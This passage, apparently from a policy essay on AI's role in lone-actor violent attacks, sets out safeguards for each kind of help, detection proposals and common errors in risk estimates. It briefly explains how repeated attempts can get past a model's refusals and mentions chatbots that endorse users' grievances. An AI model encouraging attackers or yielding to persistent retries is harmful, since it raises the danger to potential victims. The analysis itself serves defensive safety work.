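Some measures in the frameworks would also do little to stop AI from encouraging attackers. Protecting a new model from theft makes sense if it could help someone build a terrible weapon, but people can already download models that will agree with their grievances. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

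The best solution is probably a separate public threat model for lone attacks, with its own tests for encouragement and lost restraint. That would avoid diluting the catastrophic frameworks and make it possible to check whether the developers' other policies on violence work. The catastrophic frameworks should still allow for AI changing how many people are willing to attack. If they treat that number as fixed, they could underestimate the risk from a model that both encourages people and helps them.

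### Safeguards for each function

A safeguard against one kind of help may do nothing about another. A chatbot that refuses technical questions, for instance, can still agree that a user's enemies deserve to suffer.

| Function | Suitable safeguards | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement and justification | Training models to sympathise without endorsing hatred or violence; testing them in long conversations | Altered open-weight models |
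| Belonging and status | Companions that encourage users to see other people | Admiration from human extremists |
| Planning help | Checks on a whole conversation or account, not only on single requests | Plans spread over several products |
| Skills | Specialised filters for the most dangerous subjects; leaving some material out of training data | What people learn from videos and practice |
| Material help | Agents that ask before buying; sellers that check customers and report suspicious orders | Things the attacker already owns |
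| Restraint | Models that argue back; trusted contacts; referrals after human review | Conversations on the user's own computer |

Safeguards for encouragement and restraint probably deserve the most effort against attacks with simple weapons, and those for skills and materials against attacks with mass-casualty weapons. Controls on materials have the advantage of working whether the attacker got his information from a chatbot, a book or a friend.

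Several proposals would improve detection but have drawbacks. Alexe suggests that companies record signals, such as a cluster of questions about toxins in one session, instead of searching everyone's transcripts. This would protect privacy better, but a reviewer who saw only the signals would find it harder to tell a student from a plotter. Breaking Defense proposes that companies help the authorities identify accounts used for illicit activities even when the conversations don't clearly break the rules. That could catch people who spread a plan over many harmless-looking questions, but it would also expose many more innocent users to police attention.

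Heath's proposal that companies share patterns of misuse could help them detect an attacker who spreads planning over several AI products. It would be less useful for detecting attackers who get encouragement from a chatbot, because attachment to chatbots is also common among people who aren't planning an attack.

### Common errors in the calculation

A model that refuses most dangerous requests can still help someone who keeps trying, so refusals alone don't show that it is safe. If a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests and each new attempt has the same independent chance of working, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user may give up or lose the account. A more useful measure than the refusal rate is how often people with a realistic amount of patience and skill get help they couldn't have found elsewhere.

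Another error is to count every attacker who used AI as a case of uplift. In the starting example, AI users complete 17.5 of the 32.5 attacks, but AI is responsible for only 2.5. Attributing all 17.5 to AI would exaggerate its effect sevenfold.

Analysts can also count the same effect twice. If a chatbot's encouragement keeps a man from giving up, they may count him as an extra plotter and also raise the estimated chance that plotters complete their attacks. Analysts can avoid this by deciding at which step in the chain to remove people who give up.

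The easiest error to miss is leaving out lost restraint, which a test of a chatbot's technical answers would not detect. Suppose a chatbot gives no useful practical help, but half of the 100 plotters confide in it instead of in their friends, and those 50 plotters' chance of being caught falls from 55% to 45%. Completed attacks would rise from 30 to about 33, slightly more than in the starting example, where the chatbot gave practical help and left detection unchanged.
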